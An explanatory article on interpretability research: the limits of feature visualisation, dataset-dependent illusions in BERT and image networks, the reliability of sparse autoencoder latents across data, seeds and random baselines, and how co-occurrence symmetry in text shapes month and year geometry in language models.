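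To get legible images, researchers maximise a(x) − λR(x), where the regulariser R(x) penalises images that look unnatural. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) uses total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The striped row has a total variation of 5 and the row with one edge has 1, so their scores become 3 − 5λ and 1 − λ. The striped row scores highest when λ is below 0.5, the row with one edge when λ is between 0.5 and 1, and a blank row when λ is above 1. The filter is the same in all three cases, so the researcher's choice of λ determines which picture appears.

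Another remedy, used in *Probing the Probes* (2025), is to shift or rotate the image at random after every step. Moving the image by a pixel misaligns thin stripes, while larger shapes remain. Other researchers blur the image as they go, or control how much fine and coarse detail it contains. Some use a second network, trained to generate realistic images, to produce the picture. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, object that such a generator makes it unclear which parts of the picture come from the network under study.

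A similar doubt applies to simpler regularisers. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that the image that maximises a(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)). The penalty R(x) therefore acts as an assumption about which images are likely, and the resulting image reflects both that assumption and what activates the unit.

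An undated essay by the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that researchers also tuned these methods by eye, keeping changes that made the images easier to understand. Clear images are therefore poor evidence that the network itself is easy to understand. The essay adds that nobody has conclusively shown that the fine patterns play no part in classifying real photographs. If they play a part, the regulariser removes something the network uses. The images are still a good source of hypotheses about what a unit does, according to the essay, but researchers must test those hypotheses in another way.

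### Images unrelated to a unit's normal behaviour

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose feature visualisations have nothing to do with how the units respond to photographs. They worked with Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Suppose that unit F in its last layer responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. The researchers added a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image, and three more units that amount to

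B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

where k is a large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the subtraction of k silences B, and A responds to feathers just as F does. During feature visualisation, E is 0 and C falls silent, so A follows D, and the procedure draws a doughnut. With circuits of this kind the researchers could make the units of the last layer show one another's pictures, or the *Mona Lisa*. When they changed the pictures of the whole layer, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

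Their second method needs no classifier. It relies on the fact that synthetic images usually produce much higher activations than any photograph does. The researchers added units to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive up to the highest activation seen on photographs and override the original units above it. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical visualisations, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

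These results require someone to tamper with a network, which Geirhos and colleagues accept may rarely happen. Their tampered networks showed that a unit can respond differently to photographs and synthetic images, and they then looked for the same difference in an ordinary Inception-V1. For each class, they compared the activations that a synthetic image caused in every layer with those that photographs caused. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 on average and two photographs of different classes scored 0. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored close to 0. In these layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to an image synthesised for "cat" as to photographs of pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third.

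From this, Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. They allow that early layers may process a synthetic cat differently from a real one because its colours and textures can differ. But the mismatch extended into layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects, where the network should process a good synthetic cat much like a real one. The test covered one visualisation method and the output units of one network, so it doesn't show how other methods or hidden units would do.

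#### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits that apply to any method of this type. Suppose somebody knows exactly which images activate a unit most and least, along with both activations, and wants to predict the activation for a new image. Guessing halfway between the two known activations is never wrong by more than half their difference. No other rule has a better guarantee, whether the unit belongs to an arbitrary neural network or to one of several much simpler classes of function. Given any other rule, for every unit there is another unit with the same two extreme images for which that rule does at least as badly as the halfway guess.

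Two units with different weights can have their minimum and maximum activations on the same images. Suppose one unit computes 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2 and another computes 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Both have their minimum of 0 when both pixels are black and their maximum of 1 when both are white. But when only the first pixel is white, the first unit gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. So even for a plain weighted sum, the two extreme images don't show whether the activation for this third image is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The extremes would determine a weighted sum completely if there were only one pixel, but a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values.

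This rules out a guarantee for a network when nothing else is known about it. Visualisations may still help people with the networks that training produces, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

### What people can predict from the pictures

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants pictures that strongly or weakly activate one feature map of Inception-V1, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. With synthetic pictures, participants were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs from ImageNet, they were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Without example pictures, they did little better than guessing. Synthetic images are therefore informative, despite the theorem,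 but photographs were more so. Experts on these networks did no better than lay people.

The test favours example photographs in one respect, because they came from the same part of ImageNet as the new photographs and shared whatever is peculiar to that collection. The experiment measured how well people can predict a unit's behaviour on more ImageNet photographs. A unit might respond differently to X-rays or drawings, and the examples could not show this.

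Supporters of synthetic images also argued that these images isolate the cause of a response. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so photographs can't easily show whether a unit responds to the eye or to the face. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this argument in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) by covering part of a photograph with a grey or coloured square. They made one copy with the square where it reduced the unit's activation most and another with the square where it reduced it least, then asked participants to pick the copy that activated the unit more strongly. Participants were right 60% of the time without any example pictures, about 67% with synthetic images, and 66% or 67% with photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images. Synthetic images therefore had no measurable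 advantage over photographs on a task that should have favoured them, and none of the pictures helped much.

Both experiments used Inception-V1, but the result on photographs also holds for other networks. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 answers about 767 units in nine networks. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images in all nine. One of these networks had been trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to make a network misclassify them. This training made the synthetic images more useful, but photographs still helped much more. With photographs, people scored about 80% for all the networks, but this was on an easy version of the task, in which one photograph activated the unit very strongly and the other hardly at all. Scores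 dropped sharply when the researchers chose less extreme photographs. People had mostly learned to recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly, and had learned much less about how it responds to ordinary inputs.

### Newer methods put data back into the picture

Recent feature visualisation methods use the dataset, which earlier ones left out. Görgün and colleagues start from real reference images. For an output unit, these are random photographs of its class. For a hidden unit, they are the patches of training images that activate it most. The program records the values in each feature map for the references and sorts them by size, then adjusts the synthetic image until its sorted values match. If a typical photograph shows one dog's ear, the feature map for ears contains a few high values and many low ones. An image covered with ears would have too many high values to match,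 so the method avoids the repetition that ordinary feature visualisation produces.

The resulting pictures are much easier to recognise. Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to classify the pictures synthesised for a ResNet-50. CLIP classified 66.6% of the new pictures correctly, compared with 12.9% of those from MACO, an earlier method, and 69.1% of real photographs. The 58 participants in a study also scored the new pictures higher than those from other synthetic methods.

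Some of this gain comes from the references. A hidden unit that detects birds' beaks may activate mostly on photographs with grass, so matching all the feature maps would draw the grass as well. To prevent this, the method weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the chosen unit. The picture still depends on the photographs as well as the network. In one case this was informative about the training data, because the pineapple class relied on a unit that seemed to detect groups of fruit, and many of the training photographs of pineapples show groups of fruit.

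Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model, a network that generates realistic images by removing noise step by step. If p(x) is the probability of an image under that model, they draw images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β a(x))

where β sets how strongly the unit's activation counts. Suppose that 90% of images are of a common kind with an activation of 1, and 10% are of a rare kind with an activation of 3. With β = 0, the common kind keeps its 90%. With β = 1, the weights are 0.9 × e = 2.45 and 0.1 × e³ = 2.01, so the common kind makes up 55% of the samples. With β = 2, its share drops to 14%. A low β therefore gives pictures of what is common, and a high β gives pictures of what the unit prefers. The formula states openly how the two combine, which older regularisers leave hidden.

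Zhou and colleagues tested their method on 100 latents, which are learned directions used here in place of single units, in the vision model DINOv3. Four people rated how clear the shared subject of each set of pictures was, from 1 to 4. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO averaged 1.92. The raters saw only generated images, so the study doesn't show whether such images are now as useful as photographs from the dataset. The objection to generators also still applies, because p(x) comes from the diffusion model's training images. Zhou and colleagues concede that it may favour natural-looking pictures and miss unnatural patterns the unit responds to.

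### Top-activating examples

Searching a dataset for the inputs that activate a unit most requires no regulariser or generator. Every example is a real input whose activation anyone can check. The viewer still has to guess which part of the input mattered, though *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that also showing the most strongly activating patch and class makes such examples considerably easier to interpret. A more serious problem is that the search can only find what the dataset contains.

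*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows that a unit can appear to respond to different things depending on which dataset is searched. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into vectors of 768 numbers. The researchers took one vector per sentence from its last layer and looked for the sentences that most activated a given unit. For unit 221, the top sentences from Quora, a question-and-answer website, asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described events, such as an air battle in September 1940. Those from a collection of online novels described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases.

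Other units behaved like unit 221. Two annotators looked at lists of ten sentences without knowing how each list had been made. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 lists of top sentences for single units, but in only 4 of the 29 lists of randomly chosen sentences. The patterns were therefore mostly real, but they differed between text collections. Each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

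As a control, the study also showed the annotators the top sentences for random directions, meaning random weighted sums of the 768 units. Both annotators found a pattern in 27 of these 33 lists, about the same share as for single units. A coherent list of examples is therefore not evidence that BERT has a unit devoted to the list's subject.

#### Why any direction seems to have a meaning

BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and share a subject. The sentences that activated a unit most tended to lie closer together in the full space when the unit seemed to have a meaning than when it did not. The four text collections also occupy different regions of that space, and a simple linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore lie in a different region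 for each collection.

A few unusual inputs can also dominate the lists. In the Quora questions, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 units. But removing these outliers did not remove the illusion.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a subject. Along a global direction, sentences about the subject become more common wherever in the space one starts. Along a dataset-level direction, they become more common only within the region that one dataset occupies, much as going east generally means going uphill in Chile but downhill in Argentina. A local concept is a cluster of similar sentences, with no direction along which the subject becomes more common.

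To look for such directions, the researchers examined 915 words and word fragments that were frequent in all four collections. For each unit, they sorted the sentences of a collection into five groups, from lowest to highest activation, and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Chance alone would produce a steady trend in 1.7% of cases. In any single collection, between 22.7% and 29.6% of the pairs of word and unit showed one, but only 1.9% did so in all four. Chance would produce a trend in all four collections far less often than that, so some of BERT's directions seem to be global. But most of the trends found in one collection were missing from at least one of the others.

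Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating any such analysis on several datasets. A pattern that changes with the texts misleads someone trying to understand the network, but it may be useful to someone trying to understand the texts. Quora does contain many questions about song lyrics, and the list brought a group of them together. The random directions did this equally well, so the grouping comes from BERT's arrangement of sentences as a whole and not from unit 221.

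### Activation atlases

An activation atlas combines real inputs with synthetic images. At any position in a photograph, the values of all the feature maps in a layer form a vector. To make an atlas, researchers run many photographs through the network, collect these vectors and arrange them in two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP. They then divide the layout into a grid, average the vectors in each cell and use feature visualisation to synthesise an image for each average. Neighbouring images in the grid tend to look alike. Olah and Satyanarayan had earlier visualised what a network's units detected in a single photograph, and an atlas extends this to a whole collection.

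The photographs determine which cells of an atlas are filled. An atlas made from street scenes would have no cell for fish, even if the network had many units that respond to fish. How the picture in each cell looks depends on the network and the regulariser, so a strange texture in a cell may not appear in any of the photographs.

Averaging can also mislead. Suppose one unit responds to fur and another to water, and a cell of the atlas contains equal numbers of the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their average is (2, 2), which feature visualisation may draw as wet fur, although no photograph in the cell contains both fur and water. Rathore and colleagues warned about this kind of mixing. Showing a few of the photographs behind each cell would expose it, and repeating the atlas with photographs from another source would show which cells depend on the first collection.

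## Do the features found by sparse autoencoders belong to the model or to the dataset?

Units are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. In Inception-V1, one unit responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. BERT's unit 221 poses a similar problem because it seemed to have a different subject in each text collection.

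Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to separate such mixtures by finding directions in activation space that each respond to one thing. Many papers call these directions the model's features, but calling them "latents" leaves open whether they belong to the model.

### Why units mix subjects

Mixing several situations in one unit can lower a network's loss. Bricken and colleagues imagine a network with a single on-off unit. The network must predict the next word in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the unit turns on only for A, the network predicts the word after A correctly and guesses among three words otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the unit turns on for both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed unit, even if A and B have nothing in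 common.

A layer may also represent more input properties than it has units, by giving each property its own direction. Researchers call this hypothesis superposition. For example, a layer with two units could use the direction (1, 0) for citations, (0, 1) for Korean and (0.71, 0.71) for dialogue. The first unit then responds to both citations and dialogue, and the second to both Korean and dialogue. The network can still distinguish the three properties if they rarely occur together.

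### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of strengths, one per latent:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

Its decoder tries to rebuild the vector from those strengths:

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one latent and has length one. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce

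L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i z_i

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which makes it costly to use many latents at once.

In the example with two units, the vector (0.71, 0.71) could be dialogue at strength 1, or citations and Korean at strength 0.71 each. Both rebuild the vector exactly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 1.42λ for the second, so training favours a single latent for dialogue. Some SAEs, called TopK SAEs, have no penalty and instead keep only the k largest strengths, setting the others to zero.

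The preference for few latents is based on the assumption that a single sentence or image usually contains very few concepts, even though a whole dataset may span many (*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, 2025).

The choice of text can also change which latents the SAE learns, even when the first network stays the same. Suppose the SAE has room for only two latents. If the text has hardly any dialogue, latents for citations and Korean will rebuild almost all of the activations. If the text has plenty of dialogue but hardly any Korean, the SAE does better with latents for citations and dialogue.

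Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 units. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents, and they studied one with 4,096 in detail. They took no position on whether models really consist of such features or the features are just a convenient description, but they found similar latents in different models, which suggested to them that features have "some existence beyond individual models".

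### How latents get their names

An SAE produces tens of thousands of unnamed latents, so researchers usually have a language model name them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 of the text passages that most activated a latent and asked for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then read the description and 100 other passages, half of which activated the latent, and guessed which ones did. The latent's interpretability score is the share of correct guesses.

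The data enter this procedure at three points: the text used to train the language model, the text used to produce the SAE's training activations, and the text searched for examples. A high score means that the description predicts where the latent is active in the searched text. It doesn't show that the language model learned the described property or uses it.

### The text used to train the autoencoder

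One experiment varied only the text used to train the SAE. Researchers trained two SAEs on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one with web text and the other with chat conversations. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens (words or word fragments). The researchers then tried to reconstruct a known direction, the average difference between the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests. It took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to do better than a single latent from the chat SAE.

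They also trained SAEs on the base model, the version from before chat training. The base model's SAE trained on chat text reconstructed the direction more accurately than the chat model's SAE trained on web text, so the choice of text mattered more than the version of the model. The experiment covered one small model and one SAE per combination of version and text, so chance may have affected the size of the difference. The researchers had computed the direction from the chat model's own activations, so it was present in the model whether or not an SAE had a latent for it. The lack of a latent for a property is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

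#### How common and correlated properties affect latents

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each vector from about 20 of them. Some directions appeared in about one vector in 16, others in about one in 300,000. They gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 latents and the correct target for how many should be active at once.

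All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and almost all the directions they found were among the most common. TopK recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input well without finding the right directions, and rare properties are especially easy to miss. Unlike real input properties, the synthetic directions occurred independently of one another.

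*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) examines toy models in which one property is correlated with four others. When the correlation was positive, the SAE mixed some of the first property's direction into the latents for the other four. When it was negative, the SAE mixed in some of the opposite direction, and without a correlation there was no mixing. If legal texts in a collection often contain Latin, a latent for law might therefore include some of the direction for Latin, even if the language model represents the two separately. That latent would misrepresent the model but reflect a pattern in the text.

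The number of latents can also be misleading. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes SAEs trained on points spread evenly around a circle. SAEs with 4, 8 or 24 latents used different latents for different arcs of the circle. The points don't form groups, so the 24 latents don't correspond to 24 kinds of input. The paper warns that SAEs may use latents for such divisions instead of for rarer properties.

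#### How much text, and which text

The amount of data affects the latents more than it affects reconstruction. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on small samples with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction with 5 million tokens was close to reconstruction with 500 million. However, 2% of the latents closely matched latents in the 500-million-token SAE when training used 5 million tokens, and 29% did when it used 50 million.

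They also compared two ways of choosing the activation vectors. Random selection generally gave better reconstruction, but selecting vectors that were far apart gave higher interpretability scores in 79% of the comparisons. The scores therefore depend partly on which data the researcher selects, even when the model and the amount of data stay the same.

### Interpretable latents from untrained networks

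In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an untrained language model gives much worse latents than a trained one, as it should if latents show what a model has learned. They trained SAEs on the original Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on versions with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the two sets of latents got similar interpretability scores.

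As a further control, Heap and colleagues took the trained model and replaced the vector it assigns to each word with fresh random noise every time the word appeared. The scores then fell almost to chance. An untrained network still gives a word the same starting vector each time, while the noise removes this consistency. High scores therefore seem to require consistent word vectors, but do not require a trained network.

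#### Structure that random weights preserve

Heap and colleagues suggest that the untrained networks may pass on structure that is already in the text. Suppose that a word vector x is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their strengths, most of them zero. A layer of random weights W turns this into

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions have changed but the strengths z have not, so an SAE trained on Wx could find latents that are active on the same words. The equation no longer holds exactly after an activation function, but much of the structure still survived in the researchers' toy models. Similarly, in the MNIST maps of Rauber and colleagues, digits stayed grouped after four layers of random weights.

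On this account, the interpretability scores at least partly measure the data. The SAE correctly describes regularities in the text, but it is a mistake to credit the network with learning them. The account may be incomplete, because small random networks also produced fairly sparse outputs from pure noise, so they may add some of the structure. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

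Other results limit the finding. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores distinguished trained from random one-layer models, and the untrained versions of the smallest Pythia models also scored relatively low. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of networks that model chess games, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest this is because a word's meaning is usually relevant in only a few places in a text, while useful chess concepts need not be so rare.

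#### Measuring how abstract a latent is

Latents from trained and untrained networks can score equally well and still differ in kind. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. If a share p_v of the activation falls on token v, the entropy is

H = −Σ_v p_v ln p_v

A latent that is active only on "lion" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight words has an entropy of ln 8 = 2.08. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random versions it tended to stay low, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

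A latent that responds to many words for kindness is more likely to depend on training than one that responds only to the word "kind". But high entropy alone isn't enough to show that a latent depends on training, because the latents from the control with noisy word vectors had high entropy in every layer, although their interpretability was close to chance. Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary, and it is probably most useful alongside the interpretability score.

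### Partly random autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues left the trained language model unchanged and made part of the SAE random instead. Most of their experiments used Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 latents. In the first baseline, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values, and in the second, the encoder's weights stayed at theirs. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder's directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.

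In their main comparison, the partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and the fully trained ones 0.90. In a test of whether a single latent could identify a concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72, respectively. Korznikov and colleagues attribute part of that result to the large number of latents, since among tens of thousands some will match almost any concept by chance. The coherent lists that Bolukbasi and colleagues got from random directions in BERT are a similar case.

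The soft-frozen baseline, which did best, is only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction at right angles to that value, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder can also learn freely. At one sparsity setting, the stricter baselines explained 58% and 60% of the variance, compared with 79% for the soft-frozen SAE and 85% for the fully trained one. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7.

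So the learned directions matter, at least for reconstruction, but a high interpretability score is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

### Different starting weights, different latents

If a language model has one true set of features, two SAEs trained on it should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random seed that set their starting weights. They then matched each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if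 it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

The two SAEs shared only 42% of their roughly 32,000 latents for a Pythia model with 160 million weights, and 30% of roughly 131,000 for the much larger Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity to it of 0.10 and seemed to respond to fragments of words.

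Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", not a complete list of the features a model uses. The overlap can differ from 30%, depending on the type and size of the SAE and on how long it trains. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, an older language model. About 52% of the latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. With the sparsity penalty described above, the shares were 81% and 0.3% at a similar sparsity, but these SAEs explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for the TopK SAEs.

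Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the settings had an even larger effect. In the smallest Pythia model, the share of latents that reappeared in all three of their SAEs was 64% when 64 latents could be active at once, 56% with 128 and about 3% with 256. Latents with close neighbours in their own SAE were more likely to reappear, although the researchers had expected isolated latents to be the stable ones. They could predict fairly well from a single SAE which latents would reappear, so a researcher may not always need to train several.

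#### The same plane with different axes

When a latent from one SAE doesn't reappear in another, the second SAE may still have found the same part of the space but divided it differently. An SAE with eight latents can divide the circle described earlier into arcs starting at any point, so two SAEs could have quite different latents and describe the circle equally well.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea with 100 synthetic directions in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but their latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Similarly, the unstable latents from one GPT-2 SAE rarely had a counterpart in another, but the lower-dimensional region they occupied was largely the same. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises in this way.

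Removing stable latents also damaged reconstruction and the language model's next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable latents mentioned fragments of words in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable latents. Descriptions of stable latents were more often about phrases and broader meanings.

#### Stability as a test of training

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents could still get high interpretability scores. Stability therefore distinguished the trained network from the random one, which interpretability scores could fail to do. Both networks received the same kind of text, so the stability of the trained model's latents can't come from the text alone.

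Stable latents may still depend on the dataset. The SAEs in each of these comparisons were trained on the same text, so a latent could reappear with every seed but disappear if the text changed. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) tries to reduce this dependence by training SAEs on text the language model generates instead of outside text. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, this made latents more consistent across seeds. But the generated text reflects the model's own training data, so this method doesn't remove the influence of data.

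### What a latent is evidence for

The latent for country names in Supreme Court citations is evidence that the dataset contains a group of passages with such citations. Anyone can confirm this by reading the passages, and it remains true even if no other SAE has the latent. This makes latents useful for exploring and comparing datasets. But finding out how common the citations are requires counting them directly, because the latent may miss some and respond to other things as well. The absence of a latent for tax law also doesn't show that the dataset contains no tax law.

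The same latent supports only the weak claim that the language model's activations for these citations have something in common that the SAE's encoder can detect. An untrained network might give a similar result, so a researcher needs a random-network control before claiming that training produced the pattern. To claim that this particular direction belongs to the model, they should also find it again with other seeds and other text. The citation latent does not reappear with a second seed, although the region of the space around it might still be reproducible.

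Whether the model uses the direction is a separate question, and answering it requires changing the latent's strength and observing the output. The result must also be compared with a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues edited latents to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73, and the fully trained ones scored 0.72. A successful edit shows that the change affected the model's output, but not that the SAE found the direction in which the model stores the fact.

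## Why do the shapes seen in language models match patterns in text?

Language models contain shapes that nobody built into them. On a PCA plot of a model's activations, the twelve months lie in order around a circle, and the years of the last few centuries form a curve. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) found that a linear probe can read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations for their names. PCA only projects points onto a plane, so it cannot bend a straight row of months into a circle. The circle is therefore in the representation, f(X), and it may come from the network or from the text.

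Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace all three shapes to how often words occur near each other in text. January, for example, occurs near February more often than near July. How often two months occur together, relative to how common each one is, depends on the number of months between them and hardly at all on which months they are. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and prove that it determines how a simple learning method arranges the words.

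### Four seasons at the corners of a square

The proof concerns static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it stands in. Programs such as word2vec compute these vectors from a corpus, so that words that often occur together get vectors with a large dot product. If P_i is the probability of word i, and P_ij is the probability of finding i and j close together, the association score of the two words is

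M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½ (P_ij + P_i P_j))

The score is 0 if the words occur together as often as expected by chance, and it lies between −2 and 2. Word2vec approximately finds the vectors whose dot products best reproduce the table of scores. These vectors come from the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the eigenvectors v_1, v_2, … have length one and eigenvalues λ_1, λ_2, …, then word i gets the coordinates (√λ_1 v_1(i), √λ_2 v_2(i), …).

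For example, suppose each of the four seasons has a score of 3 with itself, 2 with the seasons next to it and 1 with the opposite season.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Spring | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Summer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Autumn | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Multiplying this table by (1, 1, 1, 1) gives (8, 8, 8, 8), so one eigenvalue is 8. Multiplying it by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), and (0, 1, 0, −1) also doubles, so the eigenvalue 2 occurs twice. The last eigenvector is (1, −1, 1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 0.

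The eigenvector with eigenvalue 8 gives every season the same coordinate, which PCA removes when it subtracts the average. The eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 adds nothing. The other two have eigenvalue 2. When they are scaled to length one and multiplied by √2, they put winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), so the seasons form the corners of a square in calendar order.

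Real scores cannot reach 3, but subtracting 2 from every entry brings them into range. This changes the eigenvalue of 8 to 0 and leaves the square unchanged. The square depends on opposite seasons scoring lower than neighbouring ones. If every pair of different seasons scored 2, the eigenvalues would be 9, 1, 1 and 1, and the seasons would form a tetrahedron, all equally far apart and in no particular order.

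### Months, years and maps

Karkada and colleagues prove the general case for words spaced evenly around a loop. The eigenvectors are always waves. If m runs from 0 for January to 11 for December, each month has the coordinates

( a_1 cos(2πm/12), a_1 sin(2πm/12), a_2 cos(4πm/12), a_2 sin(4πm/12), … )

Because the symmetry determines the waves, the text affects only their sizes a_1, a_2 and so on. In Wikipedia, the association between months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them, so a_n² is approximately proportional to 1/(1 + π²σ²n²), where σ is the time, in half-years, over which the association fades. With σ = 1, the second pair of waves has about 27% of the variance of the first. A two-dimensional PCA plot therefore shows the first pair, which has one cycle per year and forms a circle. A third dimension adds a wave with two cycles per year, which bends the circle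 into a saddle.

Years run in a line from first to last, so their waves have to fit between two ends. The slowest wave rises over most of the range, and the next one forms an arch. Plotting these two waves against each other gives an open curve like a horseshoe, and faster waves add ripples to it. For places on a map, the waves run in two dimensions.

The waves also explain why a linear probe can recover a date or a latitude. Waves of the right sizes add up to approximately a straight line, as in a Fourier series, so a weighted sum of the coordinates can recover the year even if no single unit or direction stores it. The slow waves give a rough date, and each faster wave makes it more precise.

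The only fact about months the proof uses is that their association fades with distance around a loop. A circle or a horseshoe on a PCA plot is therefore evidence that similarity fades with distance around a loop or along a line. It is little evidence about whether the network uses the calendar.

### Tests on Wikipedia and on language models

To test the prediction, the team counted word pairs in English Wikipedia, a corpus of 2.72 billion words after cleaning. Two words counted as a pair if they were within 16 words of each other, and closer pairs got more weight. As predicted, the scores for months and for years depended mainly on the interval between them, and the resulting word vectors had the expected shapes. The activations of Gemma 2 2B had similar shapes for prompts such as "The month of the year is January".

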